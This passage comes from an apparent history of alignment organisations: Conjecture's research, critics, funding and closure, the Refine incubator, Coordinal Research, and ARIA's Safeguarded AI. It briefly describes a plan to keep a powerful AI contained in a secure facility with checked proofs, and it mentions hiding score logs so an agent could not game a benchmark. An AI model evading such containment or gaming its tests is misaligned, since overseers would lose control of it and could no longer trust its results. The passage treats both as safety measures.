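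Leahy and Black were partly reacting to EleutherAI's lack of organization, according to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), an essay on Conjecture by two anonymous critics. The critics also quote Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who said that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the people who wanted to make models more capable going to Stability AI and those who wanted to work on alignment going to Conjecture.

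Conjecture adopted one of the strictest secrecy policies in the field, whereas EleutherAI had given its models away. The policy, which Leahy published in July 2022, covered "infohazards", information that could do harm if it spread. Staff worked on separate projects and might not know what a colleague's project involved, or even that it existed. Only Leahy had access to everything. Conjecture hoped other organizations would copy the policy, but by November none had publicly done so.

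MIRI had kept its results secret for similar reasons, but encouraged its researchers to share ideas with each other. Conjecture's policy also limited discussion inside the company. The critics pointed out that this made it harder for employees to question the company's strategy, since they might not know enough about it.

### Polytopes and sparse autoencoders

LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* lists the company's first lines of research as mechanistic interpretability, the history and philosophy of alignment, and new ways of thinking about large language models. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network is computing by studying its parameters and internal activity. One obstacle is that many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that each responds to more than one kind of thing. If a neuron responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, a researcher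 who sees it become active can't tell which the network has detected.

Conjecture's researchers suggested looking at regions of possible inputs instead of individual neurons. In a common type of network, a neuron passes on its total input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Take a tiny network with one input, $x$, and two neurons:

$$y = \max(0, x) + 2\max(0, x-1)$$

Below 0, both neurons are off and $y = 0$. Between 0 and 1, only the first is on and $y = x$. Above 1, both are on and $y = 3x - 2$. The network follows one simple formula in each region, which changes only where a neuron switches on or off. With more inputs, these regions become many-sided shapes called polytopes. The "polytope lens" treats them as the basic units of a network, and Conjecture reported that they were less polysemantic than neurons.

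The trouble is that there are so many of them. With only two inputs, a single layer of $n$ neurons can produce up to

$$1 + n + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

regions, which is 500,501 for a layer of 1,000 neurons. A language model has far more inputs and many layers, so nobody could examine its polytopes one by one. Conjecture itself soon concluded that the framework had negligible practical use, because it didn't tell researchers what to do differently when they studied a network.

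The company's early work on sparse autoencoders, led by Lee Sharkey and published in December 2022, had more influence. It starts from the idea that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity and letting the patterns overlap. For example, two neurons might represent three concepts with these patterns:

$$v_1 = (1,\, 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

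All three concepts affect the first neuron, so a researcher learns little by watching it alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activity $h$ from a list of patterns while using as few of them as possible. Training makes this quantity small:

$$\Big\| h - \sum_i f_i v_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

Here $f_i \ge 0$ is the strength of concept $i$. The first term is the error in rebuilding $h$, and the second is a penalty for using many concepts, scaled by $\lambda$. The penalty matters because the same activity can have several explanations. The three patterns above add up to zero, so the activity $v_2$ could come from the second concept alone or from all three concepts with strengths of 1, 2 and 1. The strengths total 1 in the first case and 4 in the second, so the penalty favors the first.

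Researchers at larger companies, including Anthropic, later applied the method to large language models. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), a former Conjecture researcher recalled having "helped start the SAE [sparse autoencoder] boom". One commenter in 2023 said they knew of several independent researchers who had switched to this kind of work after reading Conjecture's posts. Conjecture did influence the field, but the popularity of a method for interpreting neural networks doesn't show that it will make them safe.

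Conjecture's most popular early publication was an essay on "simulators" by janus, a pseudonym shared by two people. They argued that a model like GPT-3 is best understood as a simulator, which can produce many characters depending on the text it receives. If a user starts a story about a dishonest banker, the model will continue it with dishonest remarks, but this doesn't mean the model itself is dishonest. The anonymous critics thought the essay was helpful to newcomers but not very new to specialists. They objected more strongly to its speculative claims, for which they found no rigorous argument or experiment. One such claim was that a model which took on the persona of a superintelligent AI would be superintelligent.

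### The verdict after eight months

In November 2022 Leahy and three colleagues reviewed the company's work. They concluded that most of it had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They wanted results that let people do something new with a neural network, and had none. They thought they had spent too long polishing the polytope paper. They had also spent months on work that led mainly to the simulators essay, which experienced researchers had not found useful. Their philosophical work had mostly described the hard part of the problem without solving any of it. They were more positive about helping to run two training programs for alignment researchers in London, but counted this as indirect progress at best.

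They blamed their methods for some of this. They first looked for money from established alignment funders, which took senior staff away from research for longer than they had expected. Then they spent a few months making their research easier for funders to follow, which slowed it down. They also polished their work to avoid embarrassing themselves.

The company therefore moved to short research cycles and decided to publish rougher work. Leahy and his colleagues reported that the interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in its first six. They still thought the field needed a wide range of approaches, but because money was limited, they planned to concentrate on one agenda of their own.

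Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, broadly accepted their judgment and was especially pleased that they would share small results. Alex Flint, another commenter, observed that progress in alignment had usually come from staring at a problem for a long time, and asked how the company chose what to work on in a two-week sprint. Short cycles quickly show when an experiment doesn't work, but a researcher can't learn in two weeks whether a theory will prove useful in five years. Leahy and his colleagues accepted that risk because they expected advanced AI soon and thought alignment research had to move much faster than ordinary science. MIRI's leaders had reasoned similarly when they gave up on their own program in 2020.

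### The change to cognitive emulation

In its November 2022 review, Conjecture promised an agenda that would combine interpretability, the study of language models, philosophy and tools for researchers. Three months later it published its proposal for cognitive emulation. Leahy later wrote that the first ideas for cognitive emulation dated from the late summer of 2022, so the change was less sudden than it looked from outside. He also wrote that the company needed another year of work after early 2023 to be certain of its direction.

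Conjecture lost much of its research staff over its turn to cognitive emulation. The two people behind janus had already left in late 2022, and many of the interpretability researchers left after the change. They included Sharkey, the lead author of Conjecture's most influential technical work, which had been published only months earlier.

Leahy did not seem to regret giving up the subject. In a talk at MIT, which he described in a post on LessWrong, he argued that mechanistic interpretability faced serious barriers to helping with safety and would by default probably be "net dangerous". One reason to think so is that people who understand a network better can also make it more capable. If he was right, Conjecture was correct to stop, regardless of how many other researchers took up the method. But the company stopped in 2022 for lack of progress, and it had given sparse autoencoders very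 little time.

### The critique and the reply

The two anonymous critics published their essay in 2023. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years of experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community, which tries to use evidence to do the most good. Before publishing, they showed Conjecture a draft and made small changes in response to its comments.

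The critics thought most of Conjecture's research was of low quality. In their view, the company's posts often lacked a clear hypothesis or any indication of the writers' confidence, and the evidence looked cherry-picked. They thought all the posts together would at best make a workshop paper, which has to meet a lower standard than a major conference paper. They were also sceptical of cognitive emulation, because it was very ambitious and Conjecture had published few details.

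They also thought Conjecture had grown too fast. It had at least 22 employees but had not found a research direction that justified so many, and the critics expected it to change direction again. A larger team would make this harder, since managers would have more people to reassign and some staff would defend their own projects. They recommended that Conjecture stop hiring junior staff until it had a direction that excited other alignment researchers.

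The critics' most serious allegation was that Leahy told different people different things. An experienced safety researcher remembered him saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, when its main focus was safety. The critics wrote that they had heard similar complaints from others but couldn't give details because their sources had asked for confidentiality.

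Conjecture replied that the essay was "a hit piece, whether intentional or not", and declined to answer it point by point. It objected that the critics relied on outdated plans and on private conversations described too vaguely to rebut. It also said they treated mistakes Leahy had publicly admitted as evidence of bad character. Conjecture wrote that most of the content came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with about 15 grantmakers and the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It argued that either someone had leaked the material or one of the critics had taken part in the discussions.

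Some commenters also thought the critics had gone too far. One, who had doubts about cognitive emulation and no stake in the company, argued that Conjecture had clearly labelled its posts as preliminary and never meant them to be conference papers, and that it was unfair to expect much so early from a lab making long bets. The commenter had also heard from current and former staff that Leahy spoke openly to investors about the risk of human extinction.

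Rohin Shah, who had earlier commented on Ought's experiments, asked how funders were supposed to choose between such labs if they couldn't consider results. He thought supporters should at least be able to say why they expected this particular team to succeed. He also persuaded the commenter that advice against working somewhere shouldn't need more evidence than advice in favour of it. The critics had told people not to work at Conjecture, but softened this to a general preference for most other AI safety organizations.

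Readers could judge the research for themselves. Conjecture and its critics had similar views of its usefulness but disagreed about its presentation. Conjecture thought it had put too much effort into making its work easy to follow, while the critics found many of the posts hard to understand. Both could be right, because a long and polished post can still leave its main claim unclear.

Outsiders could not check the allegation about investors. The critics later explained that they were accusing Leahy of giving investors the impression that products came first, not of hiding his concern about extinction. This claim is compatible with what the staff remembered, and a founder who believed in both aims might well have stressed a different one to each audience. Doing so would still have left some investors with a mistaken idea of what they were funding.

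### What founder control could protect

Conjecture's founders started it as a for-profit company so that they could raise money quickly and stay free to expand their alignment research. Critics of the company understood that venture investors owned about a third of it and that the founders held most of the votes. If so, investors couldn't force Conjecture to abandon a safety project that earned nothing or to train a more powerful model that customers wanted.

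But even with voting control, a company that has spent the money it raised needs customers or new investors, and new investors can refuse to fund research they don't want. By November 2022 Conjecture's leaders had decided that alignment funders couldn't support a large expansion and that they should have built products and approached venture investors earlier. They set up a separate product brand, Lemma Labs, and promised not to build models beyond the state of the art for the sake of selling products.

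Ben Pace, who worked on LessWrong, thought the move might be "the beginning of the end". He estimated that the company would need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable, and that it might lose its focus on alignment in that time. He also worried that a successful product would show other companies how much money they could make from AI. But he wrote that the team had turned out far more competent and more focused on alignment than he had expected.

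Conjecture's first product was Verbalize, a speech-to-text service. The critics found it easy to use but no more powerful than free models that did the same job. They guessed that about a third of the company, or around seven people, worked on products. They also warned that if Conjecture found a profitable use for its models, a competitor could copy the product and run it on a stronger model. Conjecture would then have to train a stronger model itself, which it had promised not to do, or buy access to one and so help fund the AI race it wanted to slow down.

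Founder control also made the company's commitments dependent on the founders. The critics noted that Leahy or a majority of the owners could apparently cancel the secrecy policy at any time. They proposed giving voting control to an outside board if the company grew past a certain size or AGI seemed close. The founders would keep their financial stake but could no longer overrule the board. This would have protected the company's commitments if the founders changed their minds, but it would not have brought in any revenue.

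Cognitive emulation was supposed to remove the conflict between research and sales, and in February 2024 Conjecture was looking for a few more business customers for it. Ought had made a similar bet with Elicit. Research and sales overlap because a customer who needs a system to follow instructions will pay for work on reliability. But Conjecture's safety case depended on knowing everything the system might be able to do, and a customer has much less reason to pay for a long investigation of that.

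The company did not return to rapid growth. It had 20 employees in February 2024, slightly fewer than the year before, and an undated profile on the jobs website Built In lists 17 employees.

### Closure and the move to politics

Leahy announced in a March 2026 newsletter retrospective that the Conjecture project was winding down. He became US director of ControlAI, which he had previously advised. Conjecture had not published a test of whether cognitive emulation could keep a capable system within known limits, so its closure is little evidence of whether the idea could work.

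Leahy had been moving towards politics for years. When he and his co-founders started Conjecture, they doubted they could do much to influence how others developed AI. Within eight months they had changed their minds, mainly because other alignment labs were more willing to cooperate than they had expected. In March 2023 Leahy signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That November he attended the first international AI Safety Summit, in Britain, and worked with ControlAI to urge governments to pause the development of AGI.

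Other people from Conjecture took part in this work. Leahy and Alfour wrote *The Compendium*, a long statement of the dangers of the race to build AGI, with Chris Scammell, Adam Shimi and Andrea Miotti. Scammell had co-written the 2022 review, Shimi had run the company's Refine incubator, and Miotti was the founder of ControlAI.

Unlike MIRI's leaders, Leahy campaigned for a pause while telling customers and readers that he had found a technical way forward. The two positions are consistent, because Conjecture expected its method to be slower than ordinary training and would have needed other developers to wait. No pause had happened by the time the company closed.

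ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, well beyond the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. Leahy posted on LessWrong that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the first American bill to propose such a ban.

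## Smaller programs that stopped or changed course

Conjecture ended Refine, its incubator for new alignment researchers, more than three years before Conjecture itself closed. Refine's organizer explained why within weeks. The founder of Coordinal Research, a startup that tried to automate safety research, published an account of its ending. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, published an account of cancelling part of its Safeguarded AI program. All three accounts are more detailed than anything MIRI released about its 2017 research, though each comes from the people who made the decisions.

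### Refine

Adam Shimi thought alignment needed people who would approach the problem in very different ways, and in 2022 he knew of no program that trained them. He wanted more researchers like Paul Christiano, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, who had each started their own line of work. His program, Refine, paid participants for three months in London while they looked for a "research bet", an idea promising enough to try for a few months.

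Shimi looked for resourceful people who thought in ways unusual in the field. But he advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were similar. In Conjecture's retrospective, he wrote that there was no way Refine would have ended up with a linguist or a sociologist. Every participant was also weak in at least one of four traits he thought he should have pushed harder for: eagerness to start on alignment at once, tolerance for the strains of working alone, a supply of original ideas, and the ability to make mistakes and learn from them.

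Refine had five participants. When it ended, two were pursuing research bets that were not radically different from existing work, and a third was still developing a bet. A fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this as zero out of five.

Refine did well by other measures. The participants published about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Some alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply, but others were negative, and some participants had already been working in the field.

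Zero out of five is weak evidence about the idea. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically new agenda, the chance that all five would fail is

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

Even if each member had a 45% chance of success, a group of five would produce nothing about one time in twenty. Shimi also counted the results within weeks, while a new agenda may take years to develop. One commenter, who rated Refine more highly than Shimi did, expected very few new directions even from a perfectly run program and thought three months was clearly too short.

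Shimi blamed much of the result on how he had run the program. Participants spent most of their time discussing two of his ideas and getting feedback on their own. He later thought they should have begun with a short overview of the field and exercises in finding holes in existing theories. Because participants lacked that grounding, mentors had to spend time working out how each idea related to alignment at all.

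A second cohort could have fixed these faults, but Conjecture did not plan one. Shimi thought that running one properly would take more effort, and that SERI MATS, a larger training program, was already producing new researchers well. SERI MATS matched each participant with a mentor, so it was not an obvious replacement for a program meant to produce people with their own research agendas. Shimi hoped its organizers would adopt some of his lessons, and said the main thing he did not expect it to provide was outreach to people from very different backgrounds.

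Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new approaches, because it left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to someone else. He wanted to work on that question himself in Conjecture's epistemology team, which studied how researchers could make progress on alignment. This was a reasonable choice for him, but the team's work was just as unproven as the training, and Conjecture criticized its own philosophical work in a review that month.

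### Coordinal Research

Coordinal's founder expected AI to speed up research whatever anyone did, and wanted safety research to benefit first. A user would ask Coordinal's system to repeat an experiment from a paper with one change. It would set up an isolated computer, gather the background material, write the code, run the experiment and return a report, with a record of its steps for the user to check.

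The founder started the project in the fall of 2024 after finishing the MATS training program. Grant applications in early 2025 took far longer than planned and all failed, including one to ARIA. That spring, a funder who had earlier turned the project down invested $125,000. The founder parted with one co-founder in October 2025 and another in January 2026, then made a last attempt to show that the system worked.

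Part of that attempt was RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities. Its scores are scaled so that the code supplied at the start gets 0 and a good reference solution gets 1:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{starting result}}{\text{reference result} - \text{starting result}}$$

In about a month, Coordinal's average rose from 0.547 to 1.624, excluding outliers. The work took about 17 runs of the full set, 77 runs of single tasks and $30,000 of computing, almost a quarter of the outside investment. The underlying model was Claude Sonnet 4, so the improvement came from the software around it.

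The average makes the system look more evenly capable than it was. It scored well above the reference solution on only three of the seven tasks. If it averaged 1 on the other four, it must have averaged about 2.5 on those three. Some of the gain came from repairs, such as helping the system recover when it ran out of room for text, and from tuning on the same tasks that produced the final score. The founder took care to rule out cheating, for example by hiding score-log details that the system could have used to work out the right answers. Six of the seven tasks reliably gave genuine results.

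The other part of the attempt was a web application, which the founder showed to a friend in mid-February. It could start a project from a pasted document, but the friend couldn't work out how to use it because there were too many settings and it was unclear how large a project should be. By then the code had about 350,000 lines. The founder was burned out and decided to stop unless someone paid for the work. Coefficient Giving discussed a $1 million budget but declined in April, citing too little research experience.

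The founder drew many lessons about both execution and funding. The founder had tried to be an organizer, a researcher and a cloud engineer at once, had shown the work to almost nobody, and, in hindsight, should have run the benchmark six to ten months earlier. The founder also suggested that small grants may do more harm than good, because they keep a project alive without giving it enough money to succeed. For-profit investors mostly wanted security products, while a nonprofit had in effect one large funder to persuade.

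The most serious problem was with the idea itself, because large AI companies build research tools anyway, and faster than an outsider can. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made an early version of Coordinal's system obsolete and later gained features much like the founder's other tools. Newer models soon matched or beat the RE-Bench results too. More money might have produced a usable product sooner, but it would still have had to offer safety researchers something the companies did not.

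Coordinal hypothesized that safety research would gain more than other research, but nobody tested this. RE-Bench could not show it, because its tasks are general machine-learning work, which is as useful for making models more capable as for making them safe.

### Safeguarded AI

The same rapid progress changed a much larger program. ARIA's Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million, began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad". Its original aim was to get useful work out of powerful AI without releasing the AI itself. For a power grid, the plan would work roughly like this:

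1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid and specify what must not happen, such as a blackout.
2. A powerful AI in a secure facility designs a controller for the grid, along with a proof that the controller meets the specification.
3. A small, trusted program checks the proof.
4. The engineers install the controller and leave the powerful AI in the facility. A simpler backup takes over if a safety check fails during operation.

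Since nobody can predict a grid perfectly, the proof would usually concern a probability. Engineers would accept a controller $\pi$ only if

$$P(\text{blackout before time } T \mid M, \pi) \le \varepsilon$$

where $M$ is the model of the grid and $\varepsilon$ is the highest risk they will tolerate. This gives a firmer limit than Conjecture could offer for a language model, because the proof covers every case in $M$. But if $M$ leaves out a way for power lines to fail, the proof can be correct and the lights can still go out. ARIA therefore also wanted software that would compare new observations with the model and warn people when they did not match.

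ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning, and applications. ARIA's April call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), said the machine-learning part would challenge the common objection that, even if people could specify safety in the real world, training an AI to provably meet the specification would cost too much to compete. ARIA planned to fine-tune leading models to build world models, reason about them, verify safety and train controllers.

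ARIA offered up to five teams a total of £1 million to spend three and a half months planning. One organization would then receive £18 million for the research, though ARIA warned from the start that it might fund nobody. ARIA worried that the resulting technology could be dangerous if it leaked, so it set strict terms for the main award. When it opened that competition in June, it excluded for-profit companies unless they set up a separate nonprofit, and required at least £3.6 million in conditional funding from elsewhere. Applicants could write up to 40 pages on how they would run the organization and up to 10 on the technical plan.

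ARIA never made the award. In its 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that each new leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive without it, and that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. When he mentioned this shortly before the application deadline, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

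In 2026 ARIA also changed the applications part of the program, dropping its second round of funding and turning to cybersecurity, according to the program's main web page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had chosen nine teams for this part in April 2025, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). It had originally planned to pick two to four application areas in July 2026 and have working products or real trials by the end of 2027. The table shows what happened to each part of the program.

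| Part | Change | Work ARIA had already funded |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Expanded, with the £18 million from machine learning | Of 22 theory projects, 15 were active and seven closed in August 2026 |
| Machine learning | Cancelled | A few teams had received grants to write proposals for the main award |
| Applications | Moved from physical systems such as power grids to cybersecurity | Existing projects continue to their planned end, and a few may get extensions |

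ARIA's list of closed theory projects included Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory, although Kosoy's research continues elsewhere. A closed project may simply have finished, rather than failed or lost its funding early. An applications team led by the startup HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the process, and was working with companies to test its ideas.

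Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the beginning, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gave a second reason for the changes besides the speed of AI progress: countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should be used only through systems like the one ARIA had proposed. ARIA also said that progress had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If anyone can use a powerful model directly, showing how to contain it does much less to reduce the danger.

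ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that use AI to help prove that real software and hardware are secure. The targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The projects keep the mathematics but drop much of the original safety plan. A proof that a firewall works protects the people behind it from attackers, including AI ones, but does not limit what a powerful AI may do elsewhere.

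Dalrymple had good reason to cancel the award if general models soon do the work as well as specialized ones. Ammann's plan cites a model that rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would take a person an estimated two to 17 weeks. But the objection about cost would remain even with a more capable model, because someone would still have to build a controller with a proof, run it against an ordinary one and compare the results.

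### Telling a bad idea from bad execution

Shimi's account is the most useful on execution. He stated his target, compared the results with it and listed specific mistakes, so another organizer could recruit more widely or run a longer program. He did not blame a lack of money. But the program had only five participants, too few to tell whether the idea would work without those mistakes.

Coordinal's account is more detailed, but the causes are harder to separate. The benchmark makes it unlikely that the system couldn't do research tasks. The product may have failed because one exhausted person built it, because that person couldn't afford help, or because researchers would have preferred the companies' tools anyway. A small trial in which a few safety researchers used an early version alongside Claude Code might have tested the last explanation. The founder acknowledged that sharper milestones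 would have helped.

ARIA still had money when it stopped the machine-learning work, and no work had yet been done that could be judged. Months earlier, the agency had published its hypothesis and a warning that it might fund nobody, so outsiders can check that it did not invent them afterwards to excuse the cancellation. They can also see that the assumption ARIA thinks was wrong concerned how companies would release powerful AI. Even if ARIA is right about that, the method of proving controllers safe could still be sound.

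## What the programs cost and who paid

ARIA had £59 million for Safeguarded AI, far more than Ought, MIRI or Conjecture had for any of their programs. Philanthropists paid for nearly all the work at Ought and MIRI, and venture investors paid for most of Conjecture's. Some of the sums below are estimates, because MIRI did not publish separate accounts for its research programs and Conjecture did not announce what it spent.

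| Program | Years | Money | Main funders | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ought, before the Elicit spin-off | 2018–2023 | $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy by January 2020; about $9.2 million in all known grants | Open Philanthropy; Paul Christiano (amount unknown) | About four planned in 2018 |
| MIRI's undisclosed program | 2017–2020 | $6 million to $17 million spent (estimate) | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund, individual donors | Part of a research team that grew from about 11 to 20 |
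| MIRI's agent foundations | 2013–2024 | No separate figure | Mostly the same as above | Not published |
| Conjecture | 2022–2026 | About $10 million raised in 2022, and probably more later | Venture investors | 8 in 2022, 25 in 2023, 21 in 2024 |

### Grants to Ought and MIRI

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI and Ought seven general support grants between 2016 and 2020, worth $17.7 million in total. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes the first two, both to MIRI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* covers MIRI's third grant, which Open Philanthropy increased nine months after making it. Its *Ought — General Support (2018)* covers the first grant to Ought, then a new organization. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, lists Ought's second grant, and Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support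 (2020)* gives the amount of the third.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Intended to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | Not stated |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| May 2018 | Ought | $525,000 | One to three years |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| November 2019 | Ought | $1,000,000 | Two years |
| January 2020 | Ought | $1,593,333 | Not stated |
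| February 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | Two years |

The last of these grants was the largest MIRI had ever received. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. That spring it also received $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, half of what it had expected from the initiative.

By December 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million that year: $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. It expected then to spend slightly over $7.4 million in 2020, but later put that year's spending, its highest of any year, at $7.7 million. It probably covered most of the gap between income and spending from its reserves.

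Anyone who adds up these grants from several databases could easily count the same money twice, because Good Ventures supplied most of what Open Philanthropy gave away and publishes its own list. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750 of the $7,703,750 in the table. The rest was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but Open Philanthropy dropped its partnership with him and other funders made up the amount. Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists $1,333,333, which is $260,000 less than Open Philanthropy's total for the same month.

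Ought had other donors too. Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)*, a page in a grants database, lists six more grants between 2018 and 2023, worth $6.06 million in total, but doesn't name the donors. The largest was $5 million in May 2022 to build Elicit. These entries are less reliable than a funder's own page, but if they are right, Ought received at least $9.2 million in grants before the spin-off. Elicit then raised another $9 million as a company, which funded further development of the product rather than the work described here.

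Ought's experiments with human participants cost much less than $9.2 million. They ended in December 2019, a month before Ought's third grant from Open Philanthropy. Known grants up to October 2019 total $685,000. Ought received another $1 million in November but had two years to spend it. The experiments therefore probably cost well under $1.7 million, plus whatever Christiano contributed.

### Estimating the cost of MIRI's undisclosed program

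MIRI's donors mostly gave to the institute as a whole, so no grant shows what the 2017 program cost. One way to estimate it is to take MIRI's total spending in each year and multiply by the share that went to the program:

$$C = \sum_{y=2017}^{2020} s_y B_y$$

Here $B_y$ is MIRI's spending in year $y$ and $s_y$ is the program's share of it. The calculation below uses the same share for every year and assumes the program took up the same share of rent, administration and other overheads as of research.

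Of the years from 2017 to 2020, MIRI's spending is known exactly only for 2020. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget with a grant worth $1.25 million a year, which implies an annual budget of about $2.5 million. MIRI has said that its yearly expenses between 2019 and 2023 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020, so its 2019 spending was between those amounts. For 2018, the estimate assumes that MIRI spent at least as much as in 2017 and no more than in 2022.

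| Year | Low figure for MIRI's spending | High figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 2018 | $2.5 million | $5.4 million |
| 2019 | $5.4 million | $7.7 million |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | $7.7 million |
| Total | $18.1 million | $23.3 million |

The 2017 program's share of MIRI's spending is harder to estimate. In its 2020 review, MIRI called the program its "largest focus" over the previous few years, but said that it had run many others in parallel. A reasonable estimate is between a third and three quarters. The low figure fits the largest of several programs, and the high one leaves room for MIRI's other spending on agent foundations, workshops, internships, a summer program for new researchers and some prosaic alignment research. As part of that prosaic research, Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher, spent much of 2020 comparing 11 proposals for making machine-learning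 systems safe.

A third of the low total is about $6 million, and three quarters of the high total is about $17 million. For 2020 alone, the range is $2.6 million to $5.8 million. The low figure for the whole program may be slightly too high, since the work was only exploratory in 2017, but leaving that year out would lower it by only $0.8 million.

MIRI's total spending on private research must be higher than its spending on the 2017 program, because most of its other research was also nondisclosed by default.

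The cost per researcher is easier to estimate. MIRI expected to have 20 research staff in February 2020, including nine it had hired since late 2017. If nobody left, it started with 11. Assuming steady growth in between, the whole institute had about 62 researcher-years from 2017 to 2020. To find the cost of one year on the undisclosed program, one would multiply both the spending and the researcher-years by the program's share, which then cancels out:

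$$\frac{s \times B}{s \times R} = \frac{B}{R}$$

Here $B$ is total spending over the four years and $R$ is total researcher-years. The result is between $290,000 and $380,000 per researcher-year. This is much more than a researcher's salary because it includes operations staff, offices, events and, in 2020, the cost of moving people out of Berkeley during the pandemic.

The cost of agent foundations is the hardest to estimate, because MIRI did not publish the size of the team. At the rate above, a hypothetical team of four researchers would have cost about $4 million to $5 million from the start of 2021 to June 2024. That rate would be too high for the early years, when MIRI was much smaller.

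### Conjecture's investors

Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mainly from commercial investors. It also named Daniel Gross, a startup investor, and Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Tezos, as backers. The investment firm Plural lists Ian Hogarth as the investor responsible for its stake in Conjecture.

Conjecture's filed accounts suggest that it later had more than $10 million to work with. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a summary of those accounts, shows that the company owed £376,000 at the end of 2024, £20.76 million less than a year earlier. It could not have repaid that much from its own cash, since it started the year with under £8 million. Most likely, investors had provided loans or advance payments that became shares in 2024, as often happens with startups. If so, they had put in up to £21 million, or about $27 million at $1.30 to the pound. But Endole does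 not explain the change, and part of the debt may have been owed to someone else.

Conjecture's cash fell by £4.8 million during 2024, to £2.86 million. Its total assets fell by almost the same amount, so it had not just moved the money into other investments. It had 21 employees, so the fall in cash comes to about £229,000 ($300,000) per employee. The real cost was higher if customers or investors paid money in during the year. The figure covers all staff, including those who worked on products, so it isn't directly comparable with MIRI's cost per researcher.

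At that rate, the cash left at the end of 2024 would have lasted about seven months. Leahy announced the closure almost 15 months later, so the company must have cut its spending, earned more or found new money.

A dollar of venture money lost at Conjecture may have cost the alignment field much less than a dollar of philanthropic money lost at MIRI. A grant to MIRI left the funder with less for other safety work. Conjecture's investors had accepted the risk of losing their money in return for a chance of profit, and most of them would probably have bought shares in some other company if they had not invested in Conjecture.

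Venture investment and charitable funding for alignment are not completely separate. Plural said Hogarth got involved partly because alignment was unsolved, and an investor with that motive might otherwise have donated to a nonprofit. Conjecture launched with venture investors but also sought money from alignment funders. In the company's 2022 review, Leahy and three colleagues described alignment funding as "heavily constrained". Longterm Wiki lists two later grants to Conjecture from Coefficient Giving, of about $224,000 each, but these were for a technical program in 2023 and a cybersecurity course in 2025.

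Some of the donors' grants to Ought paid for the early development of Elicit, which then became a for-profit company. Ought kept a stake in the company, so some of that money could eventually return to the charity, which is unusual for a research grant.

### Comparison with alignment spending in 2025 and 2026

These programs look cheap next to more recent ones. The low figures for Ought, MIRI's undisclosed program and Conjecture total about $19 million, and the high figures, which count all of Conjecture's debt as money from investors, total about $54 million. Both totals exclude agent foundations. Two British government programs, Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project, have £74 million (about $96 million) between them.

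The comparison is rough because all these sums cover several years and ARIA has moved part of its money from alignment to cybersecurity. A complete total for 2025 or 2026 would make the older programs look even smaller, since it would also include the safety teams at the large AI companies, which don't usually publish their budgets.

MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, compared with $7.7 million in 2020, but it now spends most of its money on communications and policy.

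### Researchers' time

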